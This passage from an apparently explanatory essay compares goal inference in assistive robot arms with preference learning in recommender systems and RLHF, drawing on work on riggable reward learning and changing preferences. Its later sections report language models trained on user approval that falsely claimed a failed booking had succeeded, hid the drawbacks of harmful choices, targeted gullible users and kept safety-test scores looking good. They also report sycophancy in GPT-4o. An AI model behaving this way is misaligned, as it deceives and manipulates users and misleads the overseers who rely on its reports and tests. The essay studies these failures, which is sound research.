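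Neither of the other two systems changes its likelihood to match its display. Mullen and colleagues model a prompted user as choosing between the two directions the wristband suggests, but use this model only to select the prompt. The program then interprets the user's push as if the user could have chosen any direction. If the wristband suggests up or down and the user pushes straight up, the program may lower the probability of a goal that is up and to the right, even though the prompt didn't offer right as an option.

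In Liu and colleagues' system, the motion that shows the robot's guess is also part of its help, and users may want to resist it. The arm swings wide to make the guess clear, and a user who agrees with the guess but dislikes the detour will push back towards the direct path. The likelihood can count that push as evidence for the neighbouring object. Liu and colleagues also didn't test a robot that is confident of the wrong goal. They warn that clear, forceful motion could make such a mistake harder for the user to ignore.

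## The parallel with systems that learn preferences and influence them

A user who stops resisting a confident robot may have given in or may have changed their mind, and the robot's estimate of the user's goal can look the same either way. The same ambiguity arises in systems that learn what people like from ratings, clicks or conversations.

The parts of the two problems correspond closely. In place of the user's goal there is a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person values them. In place of assistance there is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to show or say. The command becomes feedback, such as a thumbs-up, and the user model becomes a preference model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces that feedback. Even the formulas match. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models,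 people compare two outputs, and the usual assumption is that they choose the first with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two outputs. This is the noisily rational user with two available commands and β = 1.

A robot's help can change a user's input without changing their goal, as when the user pushes right to cancel the robot's pull to the left. A better user model can correct for that. Help can also change the goal itself, as it did for the participants in the gaze study who gave up and accepted the robot's cup. In that case, someone also has to decide whether the robot should serve the original goal or the new one.

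### When a system can steer what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal test for whether a system can push its own learning in a chosen direction. The system takes actions and receives observations, which together form a history h. A learning process ρ assigns each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) at the end of that history. The expected reward function is then

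e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

Let π be the system's policy and ξ its prior beliefs about the environment. The process is unriggable if the average

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any point partway through. If the choice of policy can change the average, the process is riggable.

A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. This means that the right reward function is a fact about the environment, μ, and the system only finds out which environment it is in:

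P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

Here η gives the probability that each reward function is right in a given environment. The system's actions can affect how much it learns about the reward function, but they can't change which one is right. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The paper's example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and settles the question by asking one parent. Banking is the easier career, so the child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what the parents would say:

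- If the parents always agree, the child gets the same answer from either of them, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the answer depends on whom the child asks.
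- If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing the parent, and the process is riggable.

Riggable learning can lead a system to accept a worse result by every standard it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's score by 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because doing so earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father earns only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process leads to this kind of sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

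Unriggable processes can go wrong too. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should get a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that it ends up with a reward for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process counts as unriggable. But the agent still benefits from the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

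The proposed remedy is to learn what the process would have concluded if the system had followed some fixed default policy π₀:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

For example, someone might tell an agent to maximise the reward that would have been written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write its own note, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would have contained if the agent had been left off.

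Armstrong and colleagues tried this in a small grid world based on the career example. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking so that its reward function would stay half "banker". It went for the banker's money and earned 4.9 by its own scoring but −0.1 by the correct one. The counterfactual agent went straight for the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent walked over to ask for an answer it could already predict, which cut its score from 9.9 to 9.5.

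### Is goal inference riggable?

Take a program with a correct assistance-aware user model, and a user whose goal doesn't change. The program gives help a and waits for the next command. Averaged over the commands the user might give, its new probability for goal B will be

Σ_u p(u | a) · [ p(u | a, B) · b(B) / p(u | a) ] = b(B) · Σ_u p(u | a, B) = b(B)

The overall probability of each command, p(u | a), cancels out, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The expected estimate therefore equals the prior, whatever the robot does. The process is also uninfluenceable, because the user's goal is a fact that the robot's actions don't change. The robot's estimate can still be wrong, and its help can make commands more or less informative, but none of its actions can shift the estimate in a chosen direction on average.

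This no longer holds if the user model is wrong. In the heading example, the program pulls by −1 and users push to cancel the pull, but an assistance-independent program interprets their commands as if there were no pull. Suppose half the users want A and half want B, and the program starts by treating the two as equally likely.

| Command | Share of users who give it | Program's new probability of B | Product |
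|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.000 | 0.01 | 0.000 |
| −1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.27 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.418 | 0.73 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 0.466 | 0.95 | 0.444 |

The products add up to 0.78, so after one command the program gives B an average probability of 0.78, although only half the users want it. The average is 0.50 with no pull and 0.21 with an equal pull to the right. The robot's choice of help therefore shifts its expected conclusion, which makes the process riggable. The users in this example are invented, so it doesn't measure how far a real robot could shift its estimate.

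The formal definition averages over the outcomes that the system's own model predicts. An assistance-independent program models users as ignoring the pull, so it calculates an average of 0.50 for every pull. It can still rig its estimate by accident, but it cannot plan to, because no pull changes the average it calculates.

If the robot's help can change the user's goal, even a perfect user model doesn't stop the robot from influencing the goal it infers. Suppose A and B are equally likely at first, and a user who sees the robot heading for the other goal adopts it half the time. The probability that the user ends up wanting B is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75 if the robot heads for B, and 0.25 if it heads for A. The robot's choice of direction therefore affects the user's final goal, but an estimate of the user's original goal remains unriggable.

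The counterfactual remedy would have the robot serve the goal the user would have had without the robot's influence. An assistive arm could approximate this by inferring the goal only from commands the user gives before help begins. But it would then also ignore changes of mind that the robot prompted for good reason, such as when its sensors show that a bottle is too heavy to lift. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers would have to settle a great deal in advance to avoid this.

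### Changing the answers without changing the preferences

Researchers have also deliberately changed how people express a fixed preference. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants the scoring rules of a grid-based delivery game, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. Every group learned the same rules, so the researchers knew the reward function and could hold it fixed.

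The researchers compared two preference models. Under the partial-return model, the usual assumption in RLHF, people prefer the path that has scored more points so far. Under the regret model, they prefer the path with better decisions, even if the points come later. The researchers tried to move people towards each model in three ways. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group they had tried to influence.

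| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant score beside each path | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Train people to apply the model | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Reword the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

The rewording was slight. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Each group had only nine people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The wording meant to encourage the regret model had no clear effect. Displaying the scores worked better, but a designer can do that only if the reward function is already known, in which case there is no need to learn it.

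These interventions solve the mismatch between people and user models by making people fit the model. People can follow a rule without being convinced by it, and those trained to judge paths by the points so far rated how often they agreed with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on the regret rule.

A better fit also didn't guarantee better learning. After the partial-return training, the model predicted people's choices much better, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards under that model. Training on the regret model did improve the learned rewards.

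In this study, people chose the interventions in order to learn more accurately. But if a system could choose how to word its questions, and its training rewarded it for the answers, it could affect its own conclusions without changing anyone's preferences.

### A robot that changes the user's goal

In simulations by Tian and colleagues, a robot changed what its users wanted, although doing so wasn't part of its objective. In one task, the user steered an arm to put an object in one of three trays, without noticing that only one had enough room. In the other, the user wanted to move straight to a cup, but the robot had information that grasps usually fail that way and that coming down from above works better.

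In the tray task, the robot's reward was

−(x − θ*)ᵀQ(x − θ*) − uᵀRu − ‖u − u_H‖²

The first term penalises distance from the tray that has room, θ*, the second penalises effort, and the third penalises changing the user's command, u_H. The reward in the teaching experiments included a term for correcting the user's beliefs, but this one did not.

Influence emerged anyway, because the robot planned with a model of how users learn. It pushed harder at the start, and once the simulated user adopted its goal, it had little left to correct. This lowered the task penalty and the amount of help the robot gave in the long run. A second robot, which planned as if users never changed their minds, pushed too weakly to persuade the user. It kept being penalized for the disagreement and eventually just carried out the user's commands.

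The simulated users were easy to persuade because, like those in the teaching experiments, they learned from the command the arm executed, half of which came from the robot. A real person might see the robot's contribution as a malfunction, although some people in the bottle-clearing study by Nikolaidis and colleagues did adopt the robot's goal.

The simulations also assume that the robot has the right goal, which makes its influence look harmless. But the robot would plan the same way with a wrong goal. If its sensors had mistaken a full tray for an empty one, it would have pushed users towards the full one. Tian and colleagues note that one could also describe these users as having a fixed aim, such as putting the object somewhere it fits, and changing only their subgoal. Under that description, the robot corrected the user's mistake about the trays without changing their real preference.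 A robot that represents only the choice of tray can't distinguish correcting a mistake from changing a preference.

### Which version of the person counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim for when people's preferences change, partly because of the system. They extend the standard model of decision-making over time with a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a changes both the situation and the person:

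T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. If no policy is best under R_θ for every θ the person could reach, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and someone has to choose which reward function to use to evaluate policies.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure −100. That exposure turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. They compare eight possible objectives.

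| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Rules out improvements the system could have brought |
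| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still allows some harmful influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | Someone has to justify the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

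They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the real-time objective, because these systems count each click as it happens. Standard RLHF can resemble the final objective, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

A system can influence a person even by sticking to their initial preferences, although doing so seems safe. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

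Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It removes some slow forms of influence and makes others not worth the reward the system would give up at first. But clickbait gets clicks immediately, and a system has to look further ahead to account for the trust that clickbait loses. Carroll and colleagues cite this as one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

ParetoUD, their most cautious proposal, accepts a policy π only if

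EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making things worse for another. This permits influence that every version would welcome. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so the system has to leave him alone.

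Whichever objective is used, the rewards alone don't determine whether the system should convert Bob. If the content were classical music that Bob would come to love, the same rewards could make converting him look kind. This ambiguity remains even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the system fully knows every reward function and how it changes. Their deliberately small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a general theory of how to do it.

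### Helping someone find out what they like

People sometimes change what they ask for because they have discovered what they prefer. Someone reorganising a desk might try several layouts to find out which works. The assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues models this kind of person, whose rewards are fixed but who learns them only by trying the options.

Assuming that such a person already has settled preferences can be worse than not watching them at all. In one simulation, the robot estimated the rewards after seeing five choices. When it assumed the person already knew the best option, its estimate was worse than its prior for three of the five kinds of learner.

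The best help involves a good deal of influence on the person. In a setup where the robot could choose an option itself or let the person choose, it learned to try options on the person's behalf first, then watch what they picked, and finally stick with their apparent favourite. When the robot was trained with people who already knew their preferences, it skipped trying options for them first.

More skilled learners weren't always easier to help. In "win-stay, lose-shift", a crude strategy, the person repeats a choice that paid off and otherwise switches at random. Someone who follows it alone never settles, because they leave even the best option whenever it doesn't pay off. But the robot can tell from each request whether the last option paid off. With help, this learner lost 3.5 points over 50 rounds compared with always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted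 strategy. Across the strategies that Chan and colleagues tested, the more information a learner's first five choices carried about the best option, the smaller the loss with help (r = −0.82).

This robot changes what people ask for, but that doesn't necessarily make its learning riggable. The rewards are facts about the person, so a robot with a correct model of how the person learns can't expect to push its estimate of those rewards in a direction it chooses. However, all the learners were simulated. Real people's tastes may change with exposure, and then there would be no fixed reward to discover.

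### Language models trained on users' approval

The most direct evidence of a learning system influencing its own feedback comes from language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

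In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The user still wanted a ticket, so this is a case of distorted feedback about a fixed goal. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This is closer to changing the goal, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

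Their most worrying result came from simulated therapy conversations in which only 2 per cent of users were easy to exploit. These users had background details that suggested gullibility or dependence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. An evaluation based on average users could easily miss this.

Mixing safety data into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

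Simulated users can show that training on approval may produce manipulation, but not how often it happens in practice. A real case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and several other changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

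Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the more harmful option.

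We would expect this pattern if training on approval encouraged the behaviour, but the study is observational and can't establish the cause. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ratings given during the conversation wouldn't reflect that later regret. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

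To find out whether a conversation has changed someone's mind, researchers need to measure the person as well as the model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs and behaviour change, which distinguishes a model that uses these tactics without effect from one that doesn't use them.

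### Where the parallel breaks down

Shared autonomy works on a much shorter time scale than language model training. An arm may update its goal estimate 50 times a second, and the user can see it drift towards the wrong cup and correct it at once. A language model may go through many conversations before its developers retrain it, and the people who gave the feedback may never see the result. The robot's estimate usually concerns one person and one task, whereas a trained model applies what it learned from some users to its conversations with others.

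A user's goal is also easier to check in a reaching task than in a conversation about their career or marriage. A researcher can assign which cup to reach for in advance, and a user at home can say afterwards whether they got the one they wanted. The conversation may have no comparable answer to check against. Even in a reaching task, though, the check can fail if the robot's help has changed which cup the user wants.

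A third difference is whether the system's design or training favours exploiting its influence. The program by Javdani and colleagues may infer the wrong intent from input that its help has shaped, but it doesn't choose its help to cause that error. The robot in Tian and colleagues' simulations does plan its actions partly for their effect on the user.

A system can learn to influence users without explicitly planning to. The language model that Williams and colleagues trained had no built-in model of how users change. Its replies varied randomly, and training reinforced the ones that earned approval. The same could happen to an assistance program that learned by trial and error if its reward depended on whether the user ended up at the goal it had inferred, because wearing down the user's resistance would earn it more reward. Rewarding it for reaching a goal that the researchers had assigned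 beforehand would remove that incentive.

### When influence is legitimate

A ban on all influence would exclude much of what people want from these systems. Carroll and colleagues give the examples of education and therapy, which are meant to change the person. Tian and colleagues' program for teaching people to steer a robot arm has the same purpose.

Sharma and colleagues call an interaction disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values. An interaction doesn't count merely because it changes someone's behaviour, or because the person defers to a system or loses a skill they no longer need. By this standard, a robot that leads a user to the tray with room does no harm if the user only wanted the object to fit, but a robot that wears a user down until they accept the wrong cup does harm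 them, even if they stop complaining.

How a robot influences a user matters as well as the result, particularly when the robot could be wrong. In the tray simulation, the robot changed the user's goal by pushing on the arm, without giving a reason. If it had instead pointed out that the tray was full, the user could have replied that they were about to empty it.
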